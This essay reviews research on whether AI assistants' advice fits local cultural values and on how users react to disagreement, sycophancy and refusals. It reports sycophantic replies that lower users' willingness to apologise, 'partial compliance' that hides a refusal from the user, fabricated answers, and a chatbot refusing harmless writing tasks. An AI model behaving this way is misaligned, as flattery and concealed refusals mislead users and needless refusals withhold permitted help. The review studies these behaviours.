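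The countries also rank differently on each issue. South Koreans seldom consider divorce justifiable, yet hardly any list obedience among the most important qualities in a child. Mexicans are more accepting of divorce but more than ten times as likely to list obedience. People could choose only five qualities, so someone who left out obedience may still value it, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Mentser and Sagiv (2025), in *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce*, found across more than 55 countries that people consider divorce more justifiable where the culture emphasises autonomy. China doesn't fit that pattern well, since 79% of people there value independence in children and only 14% consider divorce justifiable. A single score for a country's individualism is therefore a poor guide to which replies its people would find challenging.

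### An audit of advice for ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) nevertheless used such a score to test whether assistants' advice fits local values. The audit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including whether to leave a degree chosen by one's parents, give up a career after marriage, accept an arranged match or report a relative to the authorities. One dilemma was close to the case of the sister with a job offer abroad, told from her side.

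For each of nine countries, the models received every dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, they received each dilemma only in English, with no country named. This produced 840 replies and no refusals.

Two other language models then scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit used the average. Their scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58. To estimate local opinion, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one of five World Values Survey questions and converted the country's average answer to the same range:

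*survey score = 1 + 4 × (country's average − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)*

*gap = reply score − survey score*

Nigeria's average across the five questions is 1.94. Some questions serve for several dilemmas, so its average across the ten dilemmas is slightly different, at 2.05. Replies to Nigerian users averaged 3.91. Subtracting 2.05 from 3.91 gives 1.86, which matches the reported gap of +1.85 apart from rounding. The same calculation with the audit's published scores gives these results for other countries:

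| Country | Average reply | Average survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The average gap across all 840 replies was +0.76. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models give Western-style, individualist advice and that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India. But in the audit's data, the gaps for Russia and China are larger than India's, and the advice also scored as more individualist than Americans did in the survey.

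The first of two more serious problems with the survey scores is their scale. According to the paper, a survey score of 5.00 means that a country's average is at the end of the answer scale. Japan gets 5.00 on a question about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. But in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry with the Japanese results, 80.6% called it a bad thing, 16.7% didn't mind and 1.8% called it a good thing, which comes to about 4.6 on the full scale. The published scores seem instead to run from the lowest-scoring country to the highest. If so, a survey score of 1 means "lowest of the countries compared", while a reply score of 1 means "strongly collectivist advice". The two scores would then be on different scales, and a gap of zero between them wouldn't mean that the advice matches local opinion.

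Second, the audit appears to have used the wrong questions. In the master questionnaire of the World Values Survey, the question it labels "divorce" is about respect for authority. Those it labels "authority", "gender" and "obedience" ask, respectively, about confidence in the government, confidence in universities, and whether men make better business executives than women. Only the question on religion matches its label. This seems to be more than a misprint, because the "divorce" scores make South Korea (3.67) look more accepting than Germany (2.35), although 11% of South Koreans and 57% of Germans consider divorce justifiable. The +1.85 for Nigeria therefore does not reliably measure how far the advice is from Nigerian opinion.

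Japan is the only country with a negative gap. Jeripity Venkata thinks the models rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. The gap itself is weak evidence for this, because Japan's survey score on four of the ten dilemmas is 5.00, the most individualist score possible. Better evidence is that the score for replies in Japanese fell from 3.90 to 3.63 when the user mentioned being from Japan, even though Japanese people are less attached to obedience and authority than most. Japan also doesn't fit a simple story of Western bias. Fewer Japanese than Americans value obedience in children, and slightly more consider divorce justifiable, so individualist advice on these matters isn't foreign to Japan.

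The reply scores don't depend on the survey questions, so they are more reliable than the gaps. They lean towards individualism for every country except India, where they are almost balanced. They also show that the models adjust their replies somewhat to the user's country. Nigeria is the cleanest test, because a third of its prompts were in English and named no country, making them identical to the American ones. Replies to those prompts scored 4.17, and adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to about 3.8. The scoring models were given each user's country, but this seems to have made little difference, since they scored replies to the identical American prompts 4.23.

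Replies also varied by topic. The published gaps imply averages of about 4.3 on whether a wife should give up her career and 3.1 on whether to challenge a manager. Jeripity Venkata describes the advice about managers as deferential, but 3.1 is close to balanced.

However, individualist advice in these dilemmas mostly supports the user's own view rather than pushing back on it. The wife writes, "I do not want to give up my career", and most of the other users also lean towards the individualist option while their families oppose it. A reply that supports her career sides with her against her husband. To find out how assistants treat people who hold the family's view, researchers would need to test requests for advice from the husband or the parents.

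### Claude's answers and 90 countries

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, five times each. The questions were chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. Pourdavood then compared Claude's answers with national averages from 90 countries. They were most similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand (correlations of about 0.85) and least similar to those of Pakistan and Libya (about 0.29). The United States ranked only 14th, at 0.77.

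For 47 questions, Claude gave at least two usable answers. On 31 of these, its position was outside the range of all 90 national averages, as in these examples:

| Question | Claude | National averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Parents beating children is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 |
| The army taking over is part of democracy (1–11) | 1 | 2.87 to 8.58 |
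| Drug addicts as neighbours (1 = objects, 2 = doesn't) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |

Pourdavood writes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds". No country holds them on average, but many individuals do. A country could average 10 on homosexuality only if everyone in it answered 10. In Sweden, 81% of people answered 8, 9 or 10, and everyone who answered 10 is also outside the range of national averages. On a question with only two answers, such as each of the eight about unwanted neighbours, either answer is outside the range unless some country gave it unanimously. The result therefore comes partly from comparing one respondent with averages. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate how extreme Claude looks. A fairer test would count how many people in each country answer as Claude does.

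Instructing Claude to choose the option that best represented its view lowered its refusal rate from 44% to 15%. When it did answer, its positions were nearly the same with or without the instruction. Even so, fixed answer options can be a poor guide to a model's values. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) found that models' responses vary with how tightly a question restricts them, and even with the order of the options.

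Pourdavood therefore also rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, the question about homosexuality became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out. The father's own parents want him to say that homosexuality is wrong. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, with "I'm writing to you from [country]" added at the start of the request. Another copy of Claude then judged where each reply fell on the survey scale. A person checked 40 of these judgements and mostly agreed.

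Naming the country made almost no difference to Claude's position. The average shift ranged from −0.17 standard deviations for Bangladesh to +0.09 for France, and none was statistically significant. In the 11 countries with survey data, Claude's position changed in only a quarter of cases, and 60% of those changes were towards local opinion. Across all replies, Claude presented several views but leaned towards one in 61%, gave a clear recommendation in 30%, and left the matter to the user's values or culture in only 3.5%. On gender and family, 80% of replies were clear recommendations, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

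A father in Egypt and a father in Sweden who ask an AI assistant about a son coming out would probably get much the same view from it. If each father holds the average opinion in his country, the Egyptian will get far more pushback.

This seems to conflict with the Nigerian result in Jeripity Venkata's audit, where naming the country did shift the advice. But the two studies used different versions of Claude and different dilemmas, and measured different things. A reply that gave more weight to the family's feelings would score lower on individualism but could still imply that homosexuality is acceptable. Claude's tone also varies with the language of the conversation, and Pourdavood tested only English.

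### Where the lean comes from

Pourdavood suspects that the values Claude expresses come from its constitution, whose principles draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model that consistently applies a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response will end up at one end of a scale. But the study can't separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of Claude's other training.

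Models from other companies lean the same way. According to the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models in 2026, and most models' answers leaned toward self-expression and individualism, though they varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 also leans this way. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) scored how closely models' opinions matched those of 66 countries, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.82 for China when the questions were in English. With questions in Chinese, its score for China rose to 0.85.

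Shared training material is a plausible cause. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) found in *The Culture Funnel* that explicit cultural content is much rarer in the data developers use for later training than in the general text a model learns from first. What a model learns early about other cultures may therefore have little influence on how it gives advice.

A view learned from Western text can still be right. But if most models learned from similar material, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

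### Whether distance from local opinion is bias

Jeripity Venkata calls the gap between a model's advice and local opinion a bias. "Bias" implies an error, but a gap alone doesn't show that the model is wrong. In at least one country, the average answer on whether parents may beat their children was 6.01 out of 10. An assistant that opposes beating is far from the average opinion there, but few people would want it to move closer.

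Opinion also changes over time. In Britain, the share of people who consider homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022, and for divorce it rose from 18% to 64%. An assistant that followed British opinion would have advised the father of a gay son one way in 1981 and the opposite way in 2022. An assistant that gave the 2022 advice in 1981 would have looked badly biased. People who hold the older opinion and people who hold the newer one would agree that the majority was wrong in one of those years, so neither group can treat local opinion as the standard of what is right. The change itself doesn't prove that the newer opinion is better.

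A developer that defends an unusual position as a moral view should be able to give reasons for it, and the model should hold it consistently. Claude's opposition to military rule and its support for women's equal rights meet this standard reasonably well, because they follow from principles that its developer has published. Some of its other positions do worse. Asked five times whether divorce is justifiable, Claude answered 10 twice and 7 three times. On prostitution, it answered 5 when instructed to give its view and 7 without that instruction. These answers look more like a general leaning towards permissiveness than a considered view. On income equality, Claude answered 2 out of 10, close to the end that favours more equal incomes, while national averages ranged from 4.37 to 9.37. Reasonable people disagree about economic policy, so an assistant that pressed this view on users everywhere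 would be hard to defend.

Pourdavood describes two ways to read the uniform advice. To a universalist, it gives everyone the benefit of the same principles. To a pluralist, it wrongly assumes that one set of values suits every society, and it ignores the circumstances in which people have to act. The objection about circumstances should worry universalists too, because the same value can require different advice in different places. A father who wants to protect his gay son may need to think about the police in one country and only about the grandparents' reaction in another. Pourdavood's scoring wouldn't detect whether Claude mentions these circumstances, because replies with and without a warning about arrest could imply the same position on homosexuality.

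Survey answers also differ from advice. Someone can say that divorce is hardly ever justifiable and still tell their own sister to leave a cruel husband. They might also prefer an adviser who disagrees with them, or one who keeps quiet. Jeripity Venkata similarly points out that the audit's findings concern how models behave, not what users in those countries want. A better comparison would have people in each country answer the same dilemmas as if a friend had brought them, and then rate the assistants' responses.

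## How people react when an assistant disagrees or refuses

People tend to like an assistant less when it disagrees with them or refuses a request. It is less clear whether this changes their minds, partly because the experiments differ in topic, conversation length and what they measured. Most of the participants were American, and none of the experiments compared how people in different countries react to the same disagreement or refusal.

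### Quarrels and dilemmas

Atakan Atamer and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave each of 482 American adults one of three dilemmas with no right answer: a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who cheated, or whether to voice a preference that differed from their friends'. Participants chose what to do, rated how strongly they believed in their choice, and then read an AI reply that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), which carries the university's account, agreement made people more confident, but a challenge did not make them significantly less confident. People who read a challenge were more likely to see the AI as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

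If the user who wants their sister to stay reacted the same way, an assistant that argued for the sister's freedom would lose some of the user's goodwill without changing their opinion.

Disagreement seems more effective in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had voted that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Participants, who did not know about the vote, read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

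| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | Imagined conflict, AI or human label | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| American participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would go back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

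People preferred the assistant that endorsed them, even though it left them less willing to repair the relationship. When they wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those the assistant had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed. The effects on judgement were smallest in the real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels.

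However, these figures don't show that disapproval made anyone less sure they were right. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement directly with disapproval, so the difference they measured combines any rise in confidence from endorsement with any fall from disapproval. They had no neutral reply to separate the two effects, because people often read "neutral" replies as mild endorsement. The whole 1.03-point difference in the live chat could therefore come from endorsement, which would fit the Michigan finding that agreement raises confidence and disagreement has little effect on it.

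### Political arguments

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, included a comparison group that encountered neither agreement nor disagreement. They asked 1,035 US adults for their views on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy and American involvement in the war in Ukraine. Participants then wrote at least three sentences defending their most extreme view and sent at least six messages to a chatbot that argued against it.

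One version of the chatbot argued bluntly. A second presented its counterarguments receptively, by hedging, acknowledging the participant's points and avoiding flat contradiction. A third did the same and also practised active listening, mainly by asking questions. The comparison group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

Participants marked their views on an eleven-point scale, and their extremity was the distance of their answer from the midpoint, from 0 to 5. Compared with the group that talked about firefighters, people became more moderate by 0.28 standard deviations after talking to the blunt chatbot and by 0.27 after talking to the one that listened. These effects are small, at roughly 0.3 points of extremity. In the second experiment, average extremity across all participants fell by more than that, from 4.05 to 3.42, so the firefighter group must have moderated too, by about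 0.4 points. Without that group for comparison, the study would have overstated both chatbots' effects.

The chatbot's style did not significantly affect how far people's views moved, but it had a large effect on how they felt about the chatbot. People who talked to the listening version were more willing to talk to it again than those who talked to the blunt one, by 1.35 standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person from the listening group would be more willing than one from the blunt group about 83% of the time. People in the listening group also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them (by 0.31 and 0.55 standard deviations on two measures) and were more willing to talk to such a person (by 0.29).

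None of the chatbots agreed with the participants' politics, so the experiment shows only that people prefer receptive disagreement to blunt disagreement. They might still have preferred a chatbot that flattered them.

### Why disagreement works in some experiments

The Michigan result and the political result can both be true, partly because they concern different outcomes. The Michigan participants rated their confidence in a choice they had already made. The political result concerns shifts in opinion, and someone whose opinion on gun regulation moves from 4.1 to 3.8 points off the midpoint is still firmly on the same side and may be just as sure of it. It is also easier to soften a position on the budget than to partly forgive a partner, and a political argument can bring in facts that a person didn't know.

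The length of the conversation probably matters too. The Michigan participants read one response, while Hruschka and Appel's chatbots could answer objections over six or more messages. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested much longer exposure in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks, about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers created the neutral assistant by adding a second step that removed affirming language from its replies.

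People with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. This suggests that the challenges lowered certainty more than the flattery raised it, which is nearly the reverse of the Michigan pattern. A series of objections may be harder to ignore than a single one. This would also fit Naveed and Fain's finding that people more often lost confidence after a whole discussion with a less agreeable model.

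Chance could also explain part of the disagreement between studies. Hruschka and Appel's first experiment, with 508 people in four groups, found no significant difference in how far views moderated, but the effect is clear when their two experiments are combined. A study of 482 people could miss an effect of that size, so the Michigan result doesn't prove that challenges don't affect confidence.

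### Choosing between assistants

Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without telling them which was which. When asked which assistant they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The reported statistical test implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, so at least about one person in five preferred the challenging assistant.

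The reasons people gave help explain their different choices. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to cite useful advice as a reason. A company that asks only which assistant people like best would learn little about what each group wanted.

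An experiment by Hall and Hart found a similar trade-off, according to Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). In the experiment, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: a validating one, a challenging one, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. However, those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model's effects were close to those of the validating chatbot.

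These studies provide less evidence about whether people would stop using an assistant that challenged them. In the three-week trial, 84% of people with an assistant completed all twelve conversations, and those given the challenging version were not significantly more likely to drop out than those given other versions. But participants received a bonus for finishing, whereas someone using an assistant at home can switch to another one the first time it challenges them.

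### Refusals

When an assistant refuses, the user has to do without some or all of the help as well as put up with the disagreement. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how much the wording matters. They showed 480 Americans requests that could be innocent or harmful and told them which motive to imagine. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a light-hearted book or looking for ones to use against a group of people. The reply took one of five forms:

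- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with an explanation
- redirection, which declines the request but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without the specifics and never mentions declining
- full compliance

Across 3,840 ratings, people liked full compliance best, even when imagining a harmful motive, and direct refusal least. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explanations and redirection rated between those two, with explanations slightly ahead, especially on transparency. The motive alone made almost no difference to the ratings, though people imagining a harmful one rated refusals lower. Participants were role-playing, so real users with something at stake might react differently.

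The success of partial compliance is a problem for anyone who wants assistants to be honest about pushing back, because part of that success may come from hiding the refusal. Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance", and some participants may not have realised that the assistant was holding anything back, in which case they can't be said to have accepted a refusal. Redirection, the closest alternative, also offers some help but openly declines the rest, and people liked it less. In the example of the sister's job, an assistant could offer general tips on family conversations and quietly leave out the persuasion, or it could say, "I'll help you tell her how you feel, but I won't use your parents' health to make her feel guilty." The experiment gives some reason to expect that users would rate the first reply higher, but it did not test the second.

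In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), explanations made an assistant's refusals more satisfying when it refused occasionally but not when it refused often. In the study, 599 people read responses to 18 factual questions, including both correct and fabricated answers. Depending on the group, the assistant never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, and it either gave no reason or said it had found too little information or conflicting information. People were also more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals, even though they rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

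In this experiment, when an assistant occasionally refused requests, people did not rate its other answers as more accurate than those of an assistant that never refused. People with a strong need for definite answers judged refusing assistants more harshly overall.

These refusals were about uncertainty, and the results may not carry over to values. "I don't think you should pressure your sister" criticises the user in a way that "I found conflicting information" doesn't, so explaining a refusal based on values could make it worse. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pasch in which users heavily penalised ethical refusals compared with ordinary answers. But that comparison can't show whether people minded the moral reason or just the missing answer.

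Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) come closer to studying refusals over values in *Beyond Compliance*, because their chatbot turned down harmless requests. They asked 22 creative writers to react to refusals of everyday tasks such as writing the start of a story. In one kind of refusal, the chatbot explained that an AI could not do the task as a human would. In another, it said that asking an AI for this was inappropriate and described what the writer would miss by doing so. In a third, it suggested three other activities. The chatbot sometimes refused immediately and sometimes first asked why the writer wanted help, and its tone ranged from humorous to critical.

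No single approach suited all the writers, whose reactions depended on whether they were exploring ideas or narrowing them down, what they believed made writing good, and what role they wanted the AI to play. In preparatory interviews with eight writers, one said a refusal would be more acceptable with a reasonable reason and gentler if a question came first. These samples are too small to show how common such preferences are, but they suggest that a writer who sees the chatbot as a tool and one who sees it as a mentor could react very differently to the same refusal.

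### Why people resist

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people resist pushback, and each suggests a different remedy. One is reactance, the motive to resist when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. Qin and colleagues name it as a risk of refusing harmless requests. If reactance is the main problem, asking questions, acknowledging the user's view and leaving the decision to them should help.

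The political experiments support this only in part. The blunt chatbot moderated participants' views as much as the receptive one did, but participants who talked to it felt colder afterwards towards people on the other side than those who had chatted about firefighters. Either reactance or simple irritation could explain this. In the earlier experiment on defence spending, by contrast, people's views tended to move away from the chatbot's position when its framing clashed with their values. Reactance may therefore be stronger when a chatbot appeals to values that the user rejects than when it argues against a particular policy.

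The Michigan researchers suggest that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. Deciding that the assistant is just a machine that doesn't understand feelings makes it easy to avoid reconsidering. IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted them when events matched their expectations, often assuming that the system was malfunctioning. Those experiments did not concern values, but people could just as easily blame an unwelcome moral objection on a software fault.

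If people discounted an assistant's advice mainly because it came from a machine, the same words should work better when they seem to come from a person. Cheng and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more and were more willing to return for advice, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Perceived objectivity mattered more than the label, with endorsement having a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. An assistant may therefore need to show that it has considered both sides, and even then some users will find an assistant that agrees with them more impartial.

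A third explanation is that pushback violates people's expectations. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the best predictor of nearly every reaction was how well the reply matched what the participant had expected. Participants rated their reactions and this match at the same time, so disliking a reply may also have changed what they remembered expecting. The explanation is still plausible, because Hall and Hart found that an ordinary chatbot has much the same effects as a validating one, and people who are used to agreement will find an objection surprising as well as unwelcome.

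People show little sign so far of getting used to pushback, which suggests that surprise is not the main problem. During the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral assistants, but Ibrahim and colleagues report no such increase for the challenging one. Frequent refusals also made explanations less useful, whereas one might expect familiarity to make refusals easier to take. It might work better to tell people in advance that an assistant will question them, or to let them ask for it, but these experiments did not test either.

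Tone probably helps most when it shows that the assistant has taken the user's view seriously. In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the style, a warm, human-like manner did not make people more willing to return, and only narrowed the gap in moral trust between the endorsing and disapproving replies. Besides being friendly, Hruschka and Appel's chatbot acknowledged what the participant had said and asked about it. A reply like "I'm so glad you shared that, but you're wrong" is warm but doesn't engage with the user's view. A more receptive reply would be "You've been the one looking after your parents, so I see why this worries you. What would change if she went?"

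### What might differ outside the United States

The Michigan researchers and Cheng's, Hruschka's and Ibrahim's teams all used American participants in their experiments on disagreement, as did Zheng's team in its experiment on refusals. Cheng's, Ibrahim's and Zheng's teams warn that people elsewhere may react differently. Qin and colleagues work in Guangzhou and Hong Kong, but a few dozen interviews can't substitute for a comparison between countries. Any claim that people in one society are more willing than those in another to let an assistant challenge their values therefore rests on inference.

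Some of the American findings seem more likely than others to hold elsewhere. Most people in any country would probably prefer getting what they asked for to a flat refusal. The advantage of partial compliance is less certain. Zheng and colleagues base the idea on politeness research, which describes how people give vague answers to avoid the strain of saying no. Where such answers are a common way to refuse, users may immediately recognise one as a refusal rather than help. They might still appreciate the courtesy, or find a direct refusal even ruder than Americans do.

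Users may also respond differently to the same moral reason. An appeal to the sister's right to choose might persuade someone who already puts personal choice first but seem foreign to another user. A reminder that she could support the parents from abroad might persuade the second user more, even though both replies favour letting her go. Reactions could also depend on the topic. One participant may see Atamer's dilemma about a partner and family as private, while another would expect several relatives to have a say.

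People who think of AI as impartial may discount its objections less, but the results on perceived objectivity suggest that flattery would also mislead them more easily. If surveys show that people in one country trust AI more, both pushback and sycophancy could therefore have more influence there.

The receptive style would be hard to test abroad just by translating it. Hruschka and Appel told their chatbot which kinds of phrases to use, based on research into how people signal openness in conversation, and checked the result with software that counts such phrases. A hedge that sounds open-minded in American English might sound evasive in another language, or too casual for speaking to someone older.

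## What people in different countries say they want from an assistant

Surveys and interviews cover many more countries than the experiments do, but they mostly deal with related matters such as bias, neutrality and safety rules. None of the main ones covers whether people in different countries think an assistant should challenge their own values. Some come fairly close, and they suggest that what people want depends heavily on the user's request and who else it affects.

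### Agreement with one company's rules

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranking four replies to each one and explaining their choices. The requests were chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All of them had to be able to read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language.

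OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Criticizing these theories is similar to challenging someone's values, since a belief in astrology or a hidden plot can matter to a person as much as a moral conviction.

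The 80% figure doesn't show that people around the world share the company's values. GPT-5 was trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training. An average can also hide differences between countries. If Americans had agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the overall figure would still be 80%. OpenAI left disagreements among participants, including cultural divides, to future research.

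### When people want neutrality and when they want a challenge

The participants also rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the assistant should do something, a negative rating meant it should avoid it, and a number further from zero meant the participant cared more. Participants could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) publishes about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 requests. It also includes a selection, made with the help of language models, of up to four highly rated criteria per request that were meant to be compatible. Three of the requests touch on contested values.

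| Request | Criteria selected from the ratings |
|---|---|
| Explain the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal | Keep a neutral, culturally sensitive tone; give verifiable advantages with sources; mention the effect on gender equality; use simple analogies |
| Help a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead avoid hiring them without being sued | Warn about legal risks; challenge the stereotype; point out the business advantages of women leaders; don't encourage men-only advertising |
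| Help a parent talk to their child about "our beliefs on being gay" | Encourage unconditional love; stay neutral and avoid personal opinions; affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as others; provide conversation starters and a script |

On average, participants supported leaving out moral or religious commentary on polygyny unless the user asked for it. But they also supported pointing out patriarchal power and possible drawbacks for women.

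They wanted the assistant to push back much more against the manager. On average, they opposed helping him avoid hiring women, even by legal means, and supported a clear moral objection. They also supported a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded him. An assistant can meet all these wishes by challenging the stereotype and declining to help, without lecturing the manager about his character.

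The person asking about Senegal wants information and doesn't say whether they approve of polygyny, so the assistant has no stated value to challenge. The manager states a prejudice and wants help acting on it in a way that would harm other people. The two cases are therefore too different to show that people accept pushback about sexism but not about other cultures. A fairer comparison with the manager would be a Senegalese man who asks how to persuade his reluctant wife to let him marry a second woman. Participants might well have wanted the assistant to speak up for his wife.

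The parent's request is harder because the parent never says what the family believes. If the family thinks gay relationships are wrong, affirming their legitimacy openly opposes the family's view, which conflicts with the request to avoid personal opinions. Both criteria passed a selection process meant to remove conflicts, perhaps because people who already agree that gay relationships are legitimate don't see affirming them as an opinion.

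The scoring had a similar problem. One version of GPT-5 received credit for affirming same-sex relationships, although its suggested wording left a blank for the family's beliefs. Another version got full marks for a reply that suggested separate wording for affirming and traditional families. In the traditional wording, the parent tells the child that their faith reserves sex for marriage between a man and a woman, and that they will love the child regardless. A religious parent might accept that as help, but some of the people who wanted affirmation might think it concedes too much.

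The criteria could also differ a lot between Kenya and the Netherlands. Hitzig and colleagues publish no results by country, though they made the data public so that others could compare groups. About 17 people rated the criteria for each request. If a third of them were American, about 11 people represented 18 other countries. Researchers could still combine many requests to see whether people in one country generally want more moral commentary than people in another, but they couldn't learn what Kenyans think about the parent's request.

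The way Hitzig and colleagues score replies against the full set of criteria also affects whose views count. The weight of each criterion is:

*weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼*

A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 10, which is 5 times 2, the fourth root of 16. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also has a weight of 10. One person's strong opinion can therefore count as much as the moderate agreement of 16 people. This protects unusual views, but it also means a high score doesn't always reflect broad support.

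The criteria predict other people's choices only modestly. In a follow-up with new replies, participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The result was similar for 297 new participants from 31 countries, which is some evidence that the preferences aren't limited to the first group. A version of GPT-5 that complied more readily with potentially harmful requests scored lowest of the five models tested, so the people surveyed didn't simply want an assistant that does whatever users ask.

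### Instructions in people's own words

Giving people ready-made criteria can influence what they say they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) avoids this by analysing open-ended answers from PRISM, a collection of survey responses and AI conversations from 1,500 English-speaking online workers across 75 countries. The survey asked them to write two to five sentences telling an AI how it should always behave.

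Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by helpfulness or friendliness at 23% and politeness at 22%. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted facts that others find unpopular or offensive. An assistant that cites expert opinion against a user's belief would please some of these people and annoy others.

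The answers most relevant to pushback concern whether an AI should try to influence its users. About 18% of people said it shouldn't, or that it should avoid bias, and fewer than 1% wanted it to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias but disagreed about its direction. Some complained of a Western or white male viewpoint, and others of a "woke" one.

The people in this 18% may not all oppose pushback. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put bias and influence in the same category, and someone who dislikes political bias may still welcome a personal question. In the sister's case, telling the user to support her is more clearly an attempt to influence them than asking what she wants, which leaves the decision with the user.

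Only 11% of people mentioned guardrails, the restrictions that stop an AI from producing certain content. Of those, 65% wanted them (roughly 7% of all respondents), 23% rejected them (between 2% and 3% of all respondents), and the rest had mixed feelings. Some opponents wanted the truth even if it hurt, so they might dislike refusals but welcome a blunt challenge. Restrictions on hostile language can also block people who need to prepare for it. One person wanted to practise coming out and was frustrated that a model had refused to role-play a transphobic parent.

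Some answers differed by region. Compared with the reference group in the analysis, Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to want an AI that adapts to the user or the situation. People from sub-Saharan Africa were 8 points less likely to ask for a range of viewpoints. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale highlight no regional differences concerning guardrails or influence.

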